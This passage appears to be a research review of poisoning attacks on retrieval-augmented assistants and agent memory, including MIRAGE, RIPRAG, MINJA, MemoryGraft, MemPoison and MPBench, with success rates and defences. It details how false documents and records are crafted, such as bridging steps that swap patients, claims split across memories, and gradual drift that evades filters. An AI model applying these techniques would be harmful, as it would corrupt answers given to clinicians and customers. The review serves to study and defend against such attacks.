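An attacker can also get all of its feedback from stand-ins for the target. In *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), the attacker sends the target only the finished document and doesn't know what users will ask. The attacker starts with a genuine document and changes a fact. A language model then invents questions that six kinds of reader, from novices to experts, might ask about the subject, and works some of them into the text.

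The attack revises this document using two scores. One measures how closely the document matches the invented questions, according to a stand-in retriever. The other measures how often a stand-in model gives the false answer when it sees both the altered document and the original. These scores serve the same purposes as RIPRAG's two rewards, but they come entirely from the attacker's own models.

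Chen and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on each of three collections, covering biomedical literature (BioASQ), financial reports (FinQA) and recent events (TiEBe), with GPT-4o mini as the answering model. They calculated the attack success rate only over trials in which the search retrieved the poisoned document. The last column below shows that rate multiplied by the retrieval rate, which gives the success rate over all trials.

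| Collection | Poisoned document in the top five | Success when retrieved | Success over all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59.3% |
| FinQA | 99.7% | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| TiEBe | 100% | 74.8% | 74.8% |

On BioASQ, Chen and colleagues also ran the attack without the score for misleading the stand-in model. Adding that score raised success among retrieved documents from 61% to 78% but lowered the retrieval rate from 80% to 76%. Over all trials, it raised success from 49% to 59%. The tuned documents also misled models other than the stand-in. Those tuned with gpt-oss-120b as the stand-in succeeded 85.9% of the time on BioASQ when Gemini 2.5 Flash was the answering model.

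MIRAGE's success rates can't be compared directly with those of RIPRAG or MONOLOGUE, because the documents, questions and models all differ. *ToxicRAG* (2026) would be a closer comparison for MONOLOGUE, but Zhao and colleagues did not include it in their tests. It also plants one document that presents the false answer as an update, and checks its drafts on a local model without querying the target. *ToxicRAG* had the highest success rate in eleven of twelve combinations of question set and answering model, including one tie.

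The best evidence that a target's own replies help an attacker is therefore RIPRAG's test without the attack reward. Feedback may have helped RIPRAG more than MONOLOGUE because RIPRAG gets feedback on how its poisoned documents fare in the target system, including whether the search finds them, while MONOLOGUE probes the target before any poison exists. But RIPRAG's test compares the target's replies with no replies at all. None of these studies ran the same training with both the real target and a stand-in, so an attacker might be able to get some of RIPRAG's gain without contacting the target.

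### What rate limits and logs could catch

The attacks leave very different traces. The preprint *RIPRAG* (2025) reports that training its attack typically takes hundreds to thousands of rounds of planting a poisoned document and questioning the assistant.

| Attack | Questions put to the target | Documents added to the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| RIPRAG | Hundreds to thousands per training run | Hundreds to thousands per training run |
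| MONOLOGUE | Six before planting and one after, per target question | One per target question |
| MIRAGE, ToxicRAG, CorruptRAG-AK | None | One per target |

Xi and colleagues acknowledge that rate limits and monitoring could make RIPRAG impractical, but neither they nor Zhao and colleagues measured how often an operator would detect the questions. If an assistant allows each account 50 questions a day, 1,000 rounds would take 20 days with one account or one day with 20. MONOLOGUE's seven questions would fit within one account's daily limit. An attacker with a hundred target questions would need to ask 700, which is within the range RIPRAG uses, but could spread them over weeks.

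Slow indexing may hinder RIPRAG more than a limit on how many questions the attacker can ask, because a trial document has no effect until the search can find it. If the corpus adds new pages once a week, fifty training steps would take almost a year, however many documents the attacker tests in each step. An attacker who posts to a wiki or help forum that the assistant indexes within minutes would not face this delay.

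An operator could also search the logs for repeated, nearly identical questions, grouping them with the same embeddings that the search uses so that small changes in wording would not hide them. Repetition alone is weak evidence of an attack, since many honest customers ask a shop about its return period. A more telling sign of RIPRAG would be a question that repeatedly appears shortly after someone adds or changes a document on that subject. To detect this, the operator would have to match the question logs with the record of changes to the corpus.

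Neither record would show much for the other attacks. MONOLOGUE repeats its target question only once, and its five-turn exchange could look like a customer checking the source of an answer. MIRAGE leaves no questions to log. An attacker might also buy the same assistant, load it with similar documents and practise on that copy. Even if an operator blocked every probing conversation, the attacker could still plant a document written without one. MONOLOGUE would then succeed on 191 of 300 questions, down from 204.

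## False examples planted through ordinary queries

RIPRAG and MONOLOGUE work even if the assistant keeps no record of its exchanges with the attacker. Some agents, however, save each finished task as a question and answer, and retrieve similar pairs as examples when a new request comes in. Anyone who can question such an agent can therefore add a pair to its memory, and the agent may later use it to answer someone else.

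### Why agents copy their past work

Language models often do better on a task when their input includes worked examples, and this kind of memory supplies examples from the agent's own history. For a new query q, the agent retrieves the k stored records whose queries are most similar and puts them in the prompt ahead of it:

(q_1, R_1), (q_2, R_2), …, (q_k, R_k), q.

Here R_i is the reasoning the agent produced for the past query q_i. The model then follows the same pattern to work through q. If the shop's assistant once worked out a refund for a damaged keyboard, that record could serve as the example for a refund request about a damaged mouse.

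Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested how closely agents follow such examples. The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the new output resembled the old output, though some of this would happen without imitation because similar questions tend to have similar answers. The quality of the saved records also mattered. One of the three agents tested, EHRAgent, writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records. It started with 100 saved records and worked through 2,392 tasks using GPT-4o-mini. It got 13% right when it saved everything, 17% when it saved nothing new, and 39% when it saved only answers that matched the known solution. Xiong and colleagues attribute the poor result from saving everything to mistakes that the agent stored and then copied.

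*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) studies agents that nobody was attacking and describes how an ordinary error can return after it is deleted. An agent derives a faulty rule from past tasks, follows it, and later derives the same rule again from records of the tasks where it followed that rule. The evidence for this cycle is a statistical association between older and newer rules, so it is suggestive rather than conclusive.

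### How MINJA gets the agent to write the false record

An earlier attack, AgentPoison, required the attacker to insert records directly into the memory. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed that requirement in *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents*. In their attack, MINJA, the attacker is a regular user who can only ask questions and read the answers. The paper appeared at NeurIPS as *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*.

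MINJA can harm other users only if the agent retrieves a record from the attacker's session during theirs. This requires a memory that all users share, as hospital staff might share one agent and its store of solved queries. Dong and colleagues argue that an attacker could also reach a user's separate memory by posing as that user, but they did not test this.

The attacker chooses a victim term v, such as a patient number, and a target term t, such as another patient's number. The aim is that any question about v gets the answer for t, so a clinician who looks up one patient's prescription receives another's. The record that the attacker wants in memory has the form

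(q_v, [b_{v,t}, R_{q_t}]),

where q_v is an ordinary question about v, and R_{q_t} is the reasoning that would answer the same question about t. The remaining part, b_{v,t}, is what Dong and colleagues call the bridging steps. These open the reasoning with an invented justification for treating v as t. Without them, the record would jump from one patient to another for no apparent reason, and the model would be less likely to repeat the jump. The bridging steps mention the two terms but nothing specific to the question, so they fit any later question about v.

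An agent would not normally produce this reasoning in response to an ordinary question, so the attacker first adds the false justification to the question. The agent accepts it, answers for the wrong patient and saves the record. This record is of limited use because the added text makes its query less similar to clinicians' questions, so the search may not retrieve it.

The attacker gets around this by repeating the question with less of the added text each time. The search returns records from earlier rounds, and the model fills in the missing justification by imitating them. In the last round, the question is ordinary and only the agent's saved reasoning is false.

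### Injection success and attack success

Dong and colleagues tested three agents. They ran EHRAgent on two databases of hospital records, MIMIC-III and eICU. RAP, a shopping agent, searched for products in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The third agent, which they built, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The attack made this agent shift its answer to a wrong letter whenever a chosen word appeared.

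Each setting had nine victim-target pairs. For each pair, the attacker used 15 questions (10 on MMLU) and shortened each one four or five times, for a total of 60 to 90 messages. Dong and colleagues mixed these with 50 questions from ordinary users (30 on MMLU), none of which mentioned the victim term. EHRAgent's memory started with four records, and the other two memories started empty.

The injection success rate is the share of attack questions for which the agent generated the corrupted reasoning. Because EHRAgent and the question-answering agent saved everything, this is close to the share of attack questions that put corrupted reasoning into memory. The attack success rate is the share of new questions about the victim term whose answers contained that reasoning, so it measures retrieval and use together.

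| Agent and model | Data | What the attack swaps | Injection success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, GPT-4 | MIMIC-III | Patients | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent, GPT-4 | eICU | Medications | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| RAP, GPT-4 | WebShop | Products | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP, GPT-4o | WebShop | Products | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Question answering, GPT-4 | MMLU | Answer letters | 100% | 68.9% |
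| Question answering, GPT-4o | MMLU | Answer letters | 100% | 68.9% |

MINJA is known for injection success above 95% and attack success above 70%. Injection success exceeded 95% in all six settings, but attack success, which averaged 76.8%, exceeded 70% in only three. Attack success was lowest for patient swaps, and individual pairs ranged from 30% to 100%. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025 and the newest model Dong and colleagues tested, gave the corrupted reasoning more than 90% of the time on MMLU.

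The gradual shortening compounds because each round depends on records that earlier rounds left behind. Dong and colleagues measured its effect by running the attack without the shortening on three pairs from eICU. Injection success fell from 93% to 76% (from 42 to 34 of the 45 attack questions). Attack success fell only from 88% to 82%, a difference of five answers in 90 that could easily be due to chance. So the earlier rounds helped the attacker write more false records, but it's unclear whether the extra records misled more clinicians.

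An agent that saves everything would also save its corrupted answers to victims, but the MINJA experiments don't measure this propagation.

### When the memory already holds true records

Dong and colleagues varied the number of ordinary questions, but none of these asked about the victim term, so only the attacker's records did. Even so, raising the number from 25 to 100 reduced attack success on MIMIC-III from 69% to 31%. On eICU it fell only from 96% to 89%, and on WebShop it barely changed. Dong and colleagues suggest that MIMIC-III questions are short and similar across patients, so a true record about another patient can rank above the attacker's. Questions with a long drug name or product description probably match records containing the same text more closely.

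Success also fell when the memory already contained an attack on a different victim, from 50% to 30% for one pair on MIMIC-III and from 87% to 70% for one on eICU. Repeatedly poisoning a shared memory doesn't necessarily help attackers, because their records compete for the same few places in the prompt.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, considered MINJA's conditions idealised and tested what happens when the memory already holds true records about the victim. They tried 50 versions of the attacker's added text on a health-record agent, using one pair of patients and one victim question. In some runs the memory started with six legitimate records, two of them about the victim. The table shows attack success, meaning that the agent used the wrong patient's data.

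| Records already in memory | Attacker's queries | Maximum records retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six | 2 | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six | 4 | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| Six | 4 | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six | 4 | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Six true records nearly eliminated the attack. Doubling the attacker's queries did not restore it, but retrieving more records partly did. In the last row, the memory held six existing records and four from the attacker, so a search that returned ten should have retrieved all of the poison. The attack on GPT-4o-mini still succeeded only 38% of the time, compared with 62% when the memory held only the attacker's records. Like the true passages that Zhang and colleagues added to a poisoned corpus, true examples therefore seem to weaken poison that reaches the prompt and also keep some of it from being retrieved.

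Many of these numbers, such as the 52.94% that the table rounds to 53%, can't be a share of 50 runs, so the number of valid runs is unclear. Sunil and colleagues also use "injection success" inconsistently. They say GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from 100% to 27% because the search no longer returned the poison, but for Llama, where the rate stayed near 100%, they describe injection success as the agent accepting the poison into memory.

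These results are also hard to compare directly with MINJA's, because Sunil and colleagues sent two or four attack queries, while Dong and colleagues sent dozens. The agent that Sunil and colleagues tested also compared queries by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. This measure favors true records that have the victim's number and similar phrasing, and it penalizes any text the attacker adds. An embedding search might rank the records differently.

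The difficulty of an attack depends less on the total number of records in memory than on how many true records resemble the victim's question. Sunil and colleagues conclude that a hospital system with millions of records would be very hard to attack. That may be so when the victim is a patient whom staff ask about every day, but a patient admitted this morning has no true records in memory. Neither group of researchers ran a full-sized attack against a memory with many true records about the victim.

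### Screening records before the agent saves them

MINJA's early queries still contain the attacker's added text, so a filter might catch them before the agent saves anything. Dong and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o screen the queries. When its instruction described identifier swapping, GPT-4o flagged 131 of 135 attack queries on MIMIC-III and 130 of 135 on eICU, but none on WebShop or MMLU. With a general instruction to flag anything risky, it caught 53 of 135 on WebShop and 29 of 90 on MMLU. On MIMIC-III, the general instruction led it to catch 123 of 135 but also to flag 34 of 50 honest questions, which would make the agent nearly useless to clinicians.

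*MemIncept* describes a dilemma for attackers in which effective injections are often visibly malicious and harmless-looking ones are often less effective. To avoid this tradeoff, it proposes sets of innocent-looking queries that work together.

Sunil and colleagues tried to judge the finished record instead. Their defence gives each candidate record a trust score between 0 and 1, based on whether its code looks safe and relevant, whether its answer matches the known correct one, and whether it contains phrases typical of poisoning. The agent saves only records with high scores, and the scores decline as records age. The researchers ran 101 poisoned queries against two versions of the system, each using one model as both agent and judge.

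With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected all 23 candidate records, including the benign ones, so the memory stayed empty. Only two of the poisoned queries got as far as this check, probably because an earlier filter stopped most of the others. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the defence accepted 82 of 151 candidates, and 54 of those 82 were poisoned. Adjusting the threshold would not have helped, because every accepted record scored 1.0 and every rejected one scored 0.4 or less. A simulation of the second check, which runs at retrieval, filtered out none of the accepted records.

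These trials tested a single configuration, and Sunil and colleagues report no attack success rate with the defence switched on. The defence also had the correct answers to compare against, which a working hospital system would not have.

Automatic judges struggle to catch even accidental errors. Xiong and colleagues tested a version of EHRAgent in which a language model decided what to save. The model approved about 1,800 new records, although the agent got only 31% of its 2,392 tasks right, or roughly 750, so more than half of the approved records must have been wrong. The agent still did far better than when it saved everything, so even a weak filter can improve accuracy. But an attacker who writes plausible records could expect many to get through.

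### Past successes that never happened

An attacker can also plant false examples without asking the agent anything. In Srivastava and He (2025), *MemoryGraft*, the attacker writes a document that the agent processes as it works, such as the notes that come with a software project. The agent runs code contained in the document, which builds a memory of supposed past tasks. The agent then loads this memory in later sessions.

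Srivastava and He tested this on DataInterpreter, an agent that analyses data by writing and running code, with GPT-4o as its model. Of the 110 records in the planted memory, 100 described sound practice. The other ten recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping validation or sending data to an outside server, and labelled them as safe and validated. The unsafe records offer bad methods for common kinds of task, so they can be retrieved without a user mentioning a particular name, whereas a MINJA record redirects questions about one term.

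For each new task the agent ran two searches, one by keywords and one by embeddings. Each returned up to three records, and the agent combined the results. A poisoned record therefore needed to rank well in only one of the searches. Srivastava and He used 12 queries that they had written themselves to represent routine work, and calculated what they call the poisoned retrieval proportion:

PRP = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_N) / (t_1 + t_2 + … + t_N).

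Over the 12 queries, the agent retrieved 48 records, of which 23 (47.9%) were poisoned, although poisoned records made up only 9% of the memory.

This proportion measures the agent's exposure to poisoned records but not whether the agent acted on them, so an agent that ignored every unsafe shortcut would score the same as one that followed them all. It also doesn't show how many tasks were exposed. A value of 50% could mean that half the records retrieved for each task were poisoned, or that all of them were poisoned for half the tasks and none for the rest.

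Srivastava and He write that the agent adopted the unsafe shortcuts, but they acknowledge that they focused on retrieval statistics, and they report no adoption rate. MINJA's results show that retrieval and adoption can differ widely. On MIMIC-III, the agent reproduced the corrupted reasoning for nearly all of the attacker's own questions but for only 57% of the victim's. Sunil and colleagues also found that poison often failed even when the search should have returned all of it.

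The set-up also favored the attacker, who wrote the 100 sound records as well as the ten unsafe ones. The unsafe records were therefore not mixed into a store that the agent had built up through real work. An agent that runs code from a stranger's document is also open to more direct harm than a bad example. The attacker's code could perhaps delete files or send data out immediately, although a planted memory would last longer and attract less notice.

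Srivastava and He suggest having the agent sign each record with a secret key after completing a task successfully, and later ignore unsigned records. They did not test this. Signing should block records that a document's code writes directly into the store, provided the code cannot access the key. It would do less against MINJA, where the agent itself generates the false record and might sign it.

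### The assumptions behind the high figures

MINJA's figures depend on users sharing one memory, so the 76.8% average does not apply to personal assistants that keep a separate memory for each user. It is more relevant to agents that serve many people at a hospital, company or shop and learn from all of them.

In a shared memory, the number of true records about the victim also matters. An operator could fill some gaps by adding checked examples for new patients or products before anyone asks about them. Retrieving fewer records would also have helped in the experiment by Sunil and colleagues, but only because true records ranked above the poisoned ones. If the attacker's records rank highest, retrieving fewer records may return only the attacker's.

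The attack is possible because the agents save records automatically. RAP was more selective than EHRAgent and kept only tasks that had gone as the user wanted, but this did not protect it because the user was the attacker, who wanted the wrong product. Dash and colleagues see a general trade-off, since saving and retrieving aggressively helps agents with long tasks but also exposes them to more poison. Results from Xiong and colleagues suggest that the trade-off is milder for saving than it first appears, because EHRAgent was most accurate when it kept about 1,000 checked records and least accurate when it kept all 2,400. However, it is hard to find someone other than the user who can check the records.

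## False claims split up, repeated or shifted over several interactions

A filter that screens records one at a time can miss a false claim that an attacker has split among several records, none of which looks wrong on its own. Repeating a claim may also lead the memory writer to treat it as important, and an attacker may avoid notice by changing a stored rule in small steps. The evidence is best for split claims, because researchers have removed the pieces from an assistant's input and checked whether its answer changed.

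### Claims divided among several memories

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested split claims on ten language models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-5. The benchmark's 1,227 cases cover office work, coding, web searches and similar tasks. Each case starts with true background records in the assistant's memory. The attacker's text then enters memory through a user's message, a tool's output or a message from another agent. Later, the assistant receives an ordinary request to which that memory is relevant.

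The benchmark has three levels, which differ in how the memory holds the harmful content:

- At level 1, a single entry states the false claim outright, such as a note that the shop never takes back laptops.
- At level 2, several plausible entries mislead only in combination. One might place a certain laptop in the clearance range, and another might say that the shop doesn't take back clearance goods.
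- At level 3, a single entry has little effect until a particular situation arises. A false rule about returns during the January sale would do nothing until January.

Only level 2 involves accumulation. The dormant entries at level 3 resemble the sleeper memories that Pulipaka and colleagues study.

Gao and colleagues measure the share of requests that got the answer the attacker wanted. With no defence, the share was 45.4% for single harmful entries, 51.7% for split claims and 76.7% for dormant entries. When the attacker's text was absent, the models answered 94.4% of requests correctly. GPT-5 was the most accurate without poison (97.1%) but had the highest overall corruption rate with it (66.9%). GPT-4o had the lowest, at 54.7%.

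These rates cover only retrieval and use, because the undefended system saves everything the attacker sends. *MemPoison* (2026), a different paper with the same name, criticises earlier work for assuming that agents store everything they receive, since many extract and rewrite information first. An agent that stores information selectively might drop one piece of a split claim as unimportant, and the attack would then fail.

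The gap of six percentage points between split claims and single entries is also weak evidence that splitting makes a claim more persuasive. The levels share the same underlying scenarios, but their cases were selected differently. Human reviewers checked 2,575 candidates, rejected 1,007 and marked 726 for major revision. Most of the rejected cases were single entries, often because the false content was too explicit or unrealistic. Most of those marked for revision were split claims whose pieces had failed to produce the intended effect together. Gao and colleagues reworded or restructured the ones they could repair and discarded the rest, so the 51.7% for split claims was measured after these repairs.

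Split claims were difficult to write because each piece had to sound natural alone, while the full set still had to lead the model to the false conclusion. Of 4,270 candidate split claims, 253 (6%) reached the final benchmark, compared with 9% of single entries and 14% of dormant ones. Removing duplicates and balancing the subjects caused some of that loss, but Gao and colleagues attribute the small number of split cases to the difficulty of writing them.

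### Removing memories to see which ones mattered

A corrupted answer doesn't prove that the pieces worked together, since one of them might have misled the assistant by itself. Gao and colleagues therefore deleted memories from the model's input and repeated the request. Let r be the answer with all the retrieved memories present, and r_{−i} the answer without memory i. The influence of that memory is

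Δ_i = d(r, r_{−i}),

where d measures how much the two answers differ. For two memories i and j, the interaction is

Ω_ij = Δ_i + Δ_j − d(r, r_{−ij}),

where r_{−ij} is the answer without either of them.

Suppose the shop's assistant has retrieved both false notes about the laptop and wrongly refuses a return. Let d be 1 if removing one or both notes corrects the answer and 0 if the answer stays wrong. Removing the note that places the laptop in the clearance range corrects the answer, because the clearance rule no longer applies to the laptop. Removing the note about clearance goods also corrects it, since the assistant then has no reason to refuse a clearance laptop. The answer is also correct with both notes removed, so d is 1 in all three cases and the interaction is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

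Other pairs of memories give different results:

| Pair of memories | Effect of removing the first | Effect of removing the second | Effect of removing both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pieces, both needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One harmful entry and one irrelevant entry | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two copies of one false claim | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

In the last row, removing one copy changes nothing because the other still misleads the assistant. A defender who tested memories by removing them one at a time would wrongly conclude that both copies were harmless. The same test would expose both pieces of the split claim, even though neither looks harmful when read alone.

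In their experiment, Gao and colleagues used a graded score for how closely an answer matched the one the attacker wanted. Removing all the pieces of a split claim lowered this score by 0.478 on average and corrected 88.9% of the corrupted answers. The average interaction was 0.176, and this positive value means the pieces had more effect together than their separate effects would explain, which is direct evidence of accumulation. The interaction would have equalled the full 0.478 if every piece had been indispensable in every case, so some pieces probably had an effect without the others or contributed nothing.

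The test also measures how dormant the level 3 entries were. Removing an entry lowered the score by 0.414 in the situation meant to activate it, 0.242 more than in an ordinary situation. This implies an average drop of about 0.17 in ordinary situations, so the entries already had some effect before their trigger appeared, though a weaker one.

Gao and colleagues knew which memories were poisoned and could remove exactly those. A defender would have to try removing different memories and combinations of them. With three retrieved memories, testing each one and each pair takes six extra runs of the model per request. With twenty, it takes 210, and three copies of one false claim could still go undetected, because removing any two leaves the third. *DriftGuard* (2026) nevertheless proposes using each memory's causal contribution to detect poisoning while an assistant is running. It also describes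 MemCollusion, an attack that, like the cooperating queries of *MemIncept*, combines entries that look harmless separately.

### Getting every piece into the same answer

A false claim split across several records can fail in more ways than one stored in a single record. In Gao and colleagues' main experiments, the search returned only the three records that shared the most words with the request, and the attacker needed several of those to be pieces of the claim. If each piece had an independent 80% chance of being retrieved, two pieces would both appear 64% of the time, and three would all appear 51% of the time. In practice, the chances are not independent. Pieces may rank highly together because they concern the same subject, or they may compete with each other and with true records for the same places.

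Gao and colleagues traced poisoned entries through systems that filtered what they saved, to see where attacks failed. The filters blocked 40.2% of attacks that used a single harmful entry, while 25.8% corrupted an answer. Attacks that used dormant entries corrupted an answer 47.2% of the time. Among split claims, 38.6% got past the filter, but the search did not return all their pieces. When the search returned every piece, 83.6% took effect.

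The 83.6% applies only to split claims that passed both the filter and the search. Since 38.6% of all split claims were lost at the search, at most about 61% could have reached the model complete, and at most about 51% could have taken effect. The true share must be lower, because the filters also blocked some. All these figures are averages over models, memory formats and filters, some of which were much weaker than others.

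How the memory stores text also affects the attack. Of the three formats Gao and colleagues compared, the most vulnerable kept each entry whole, and the most resistant broke entries into separate sentences. A search might then return only the sentence closest to the request. This format in effect splits even a single entry, so the attacker faces the same retrieval problem as with a claim split over several interactions.

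The third format kept the original entries together with notes and a summary of the whole episode. It was less vulnerable overall than storing entries whole, because summarising removed some of the harmful content. For split claims, though, a summary could help the attacker by putting all the pieces into one record. Gao and colleagues don't report the results for split claims by format, so it's unclear whether this happened.

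Retrieving more records would probably help the attacker too. In the health-record experiment by Sunil and colleagues, raising the retrieval limit from three records to ten restored much of the effectiveness of an attack that true records had nearly eliminated. If an assistant loaded its entire memory into every session, a split claim would not depend on retrieval at all, only on the memory writer saving each piece and the model combining them.

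### When splitting helps against defences

Gao and colleagues tested twelve defences. For five of them, the table shows the share of requests that still received the attacker's answer, averaged over the ten models.

| Defence | Single harmful entry | Split claim | Dormant entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Ranking less trusted sources lower | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Filter for unfamiliar content | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% |
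| Consistency check | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language model as judge | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Source ranking, unfamiliar-content filter and consistency check combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The consistency check compares each new entry with trusted memories before the system saves it. It adds up to 0.45 points for words in common with a trusted memory, 0.35 for conflicting details such as a different email address, and 0.20 for language that announces a change. It rejects any entry that scores above 0.58. An entry that directly replaces a known fact can easily exceed that, but one that adds a compatible detail about a familiar subject can't score more than 0.45, however misleading it will be once the other pieces arrive. That explains why the check stopped nine in ten of the otherwise successful single-entry attacks but little more than half of the split ones.

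Ranking sources by trust hardly affected single harmful entries, but it worked better against split claims than any other defence used alone. This defence saves everything but multiplies each record's relevance score by a weight, from 1 for the original background records down to 0.3 for messages from other agents. The likely reason for the difference is that a single entry needs only one of the three places in the search results, while a split claim can fail if any of its pieces loses its place. The filter for unfamiliar content may work against split claims for the same reason, since it only has to reject one piece.

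Splitting a claim therefore helps an attacker against defences that look for an explicit contradiction, but hurts against those that remove or demote some records whatever they claim. With source ranking, the attacker would have succeeded more than twice as often with a single entry as with a split claim. Gao and colleagues emphasise that filters applied when an entry is saved are inherently unable to detect harm that arises later, and the higher residual rates for split and dormant entries support this point. Even so, the combined defence cut the success of split claims by more than three quarters.

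Another approach is to examine the entries as a group. *MemShield* reports that Llama-3.1-70B caught only 31% of coordinated poison when it judged entries one at a time. A detector that looked for entries with the same author, timing or context caught at least 93%. Poisoned entries that arrive weeks apart from different sources would presumably be harder to link this way.

One of the filters Gao and colleagues tested, which rejected text to which a language model assigned low probability, was not useful. Accuracy on clean requests fell from 94% to 61%, and the success rate of single harmful entries rose slightly, to 50.5%. Fluent poisoned text often reads more naturally than true technical records full of addresses and settings. The filter may therefore have discarded true records that would have competed with the false ones, which could explain the rise.

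The other defences appear to reduce clean accuracy very little. The combined defence, for instance, kept it at 93.8%. But the requests used to measure this depended on the original background records, which the consistency check and the unfamiliar-content filter accept automatically. The figure therefore doesn't show how often these filters would reject a legitimate update, such as a new return period. Gao and colleagues set the adjustable thresholds to keep about 85% of harmless records, which implies that a system could lose roughly one in seven. For comparison, they also tested a system that refused every update. It reduced corruption to 3.7%, but the assistant correctly answered only 2.2% of requests that depended on a legitimate update.

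### Repeating a claim within a session

When a false claim is repeated rather than split up, every copy contains the whole claim. The repetition is meant to influence what the assistant saves to memory. When the model compresses a long session into a few lasting notes, it has to select the important points, and it may rate a point that comes up several times as more important than one that comes up once. The repetitions might all come from one web page whose author wanted the claim saved.

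This is one of six attack classes in MPBench, the benchmark that Dash and colleagues used to test OpenClaw and HERMES. The first percentage in each cell below is the share of attempts that the agent saved. The second is the share of saved entries that changed its behaviour in a follow-up session. Their product is the share of all attempts that were saved and then changed its behaviour.

| Attack | OpenClaw | HERMES |
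|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember something | 18.3% × 44.2% = 8.1% | 42.7% × 86.3% = 36.8% |
| Command that takes effect when the user agrees to something | 67.9% × 13.8% = 9.4% | 76.0% × 92.8% = 70.5% |
| Repeated claim | 45.1% × 11.3% = 5.1% | 85.2% × 69.9% = 59.5% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.3% × 5.9% = 0.5% | 64.5% × 42.1% = 27.2% |
| Record of a past success that never happened | 31.7% × 11.7% = 3.7% | 73.3% × 35.5% = 26.0% |
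| Harmful step in a saved procedure | Does not apply | 58.3% × 61.7% = 36.0% |

Dash and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 50.46% and a retrieval success rate of 41.05%, each the midpoint between the two agents' averages. The retrieval rate covers only attacks that had already been saved. About 24% of all attacks affected a later session, based on the average of the products in the table.

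On HERMES, repeated claims had the highest write rate of any attack and the second-highest overall success. HERMES begins compressing its memory at 2,200 characters, or about one page, so an attacker's document can easily trigger compression. OpenClaw saved nearly half of the repeated claims but later acted on few of them. Repetition may have got these claims into memory without making the agent more likely to look them up.

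MPBench shows that agents often save repeated claims, but it does not isolate the effect of repetition. In the repetition attacks, Dash and colleagues always repeated the claim at least three times and did not test the same claim stated once. Both agents saved the plausible false facts, which were stated only once, much less often, but the attacks also differed in other ways. Some of the repeated claims were commands, while others looked like policy lines or footnotes. The repeated claims were meant to enter memory when the agent compressed its session, whereas the false facts relied on the agent's standing instructions about what to save.

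It also does not test repetition over time, because the repeated statements appeared in different sections of the material that the agent read for one task. If an attacker placed the claim in several emails over a month, the memory writer would make a separate decision about each one. Some systems might merge the copies into one entry, which would hide their common source. Others might save them separately, and the copies could then crowd true records out of the search results.

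All the tests used one model, GPT-OSS-120B. For email, chat and web tasks, Dash and colleagues gave the agent the attacker's text in a block labelled as untrusted, whereas a deployed agent would usually fetch it with a tool. They told the agent to treat the block as outside data, so the high write rates on HERMES occurred despite an explicit warning about the source.

Dash and colleagues tested four detectors designed for hidden instructions and found that they gave partial protection. The best, PromptArmor, caught 84% of attacks with visible signals, including repeated claims, and 43% of attacks written to look like ordinary facts or records. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. Retraining a smaller detector, PIGuard, on memory attacks raised its detection of ordinary-looking attacks from 18% to 47%, but it then wrongly flagged 5% of harmless texts.

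### A harmful procedure that runs again and again

The assistant's own behaviour might also reinforce a false claim after the attacker has gone. HERMES turns completed tasks into saved procedures, which it can load for similar tasks and revise after using them. Dash and colleagues argue that this reuse and revision would strengthen a harmful step planted in a procedure. Each time the procedure ran without an error, the agent would treat every step as confirmed. Later revisions would build on the harmful step, and other steps might come to depend on its output, so that deleting it could break the procedure.

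Dash and colleagues measured only the beginning of this process. HERMES saved a harmful procedure in 58.3% of tests, and 61.7% of the saved procedures influenced a follow-up session, which is evidence of persistence. They did not run the procedures repeatedly to see whether the influence grew, so the strengthening is a prediction based on the agent's design.

A test could compare agents that had used the same harmful procedure once, five times and twenty times. If the harmful step became more likely to affect a new task after more uses, the effect would be compounding, because it would have grown without further input from the attacker. Repeating the comparison with automatic revision turned off would show whether revision caused the increase.

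In an experiment by Xiong and colleagues, EHRAgent became less accurate when it saved and copied its own mistakes, which gives some reason to expect that revision could strengthen the attack. But revision could also weaken it. An agent looking for a shorter way to do a task might remove a step that contributed nothing, and each extra run gives the user another chance to notice something wrong. Which effect is stronger could depend on whether the task seems to need the harmful step, as it might if the step fetches a file.

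### Small changes over many steps

In a gradual shift, the attacker changes what the assistant remembers a little at a time, and each new version becomes the background for the next. This requires neither a hidden combination nor a repeated statement. Researchers at the University of Regina and the University of Calgary examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. The attacks were of four types, which the researchers call chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. One of the researchers described the work in an article for The Conversation.

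Some attacks looked like normal behaviour for much of the interaction. Evaluations of individual steps missed slow drift and backdoor attacks in particular, which became apparent only when they affected later interactions. An evaluator who checked the agent just after it read the attacker's text would find it working normally and might conclude that the attack had failed. The article gives no detection or success rates and does not name the models, so the size of the problem is unclear.

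Checking each change separately can miss a large total change when the drift is slow. Suppose the shop's assistant may refund up to $20 without a receipt, and a series of messages leads it to save a limit that is $5 higher each time. After ten changes, the limit is $70. A filter that flags any increase of more than $10 over the previous entry would miss all ten changes, but if it compared each new limit with the original $20, it would flag the third change, when the limit reached $35.

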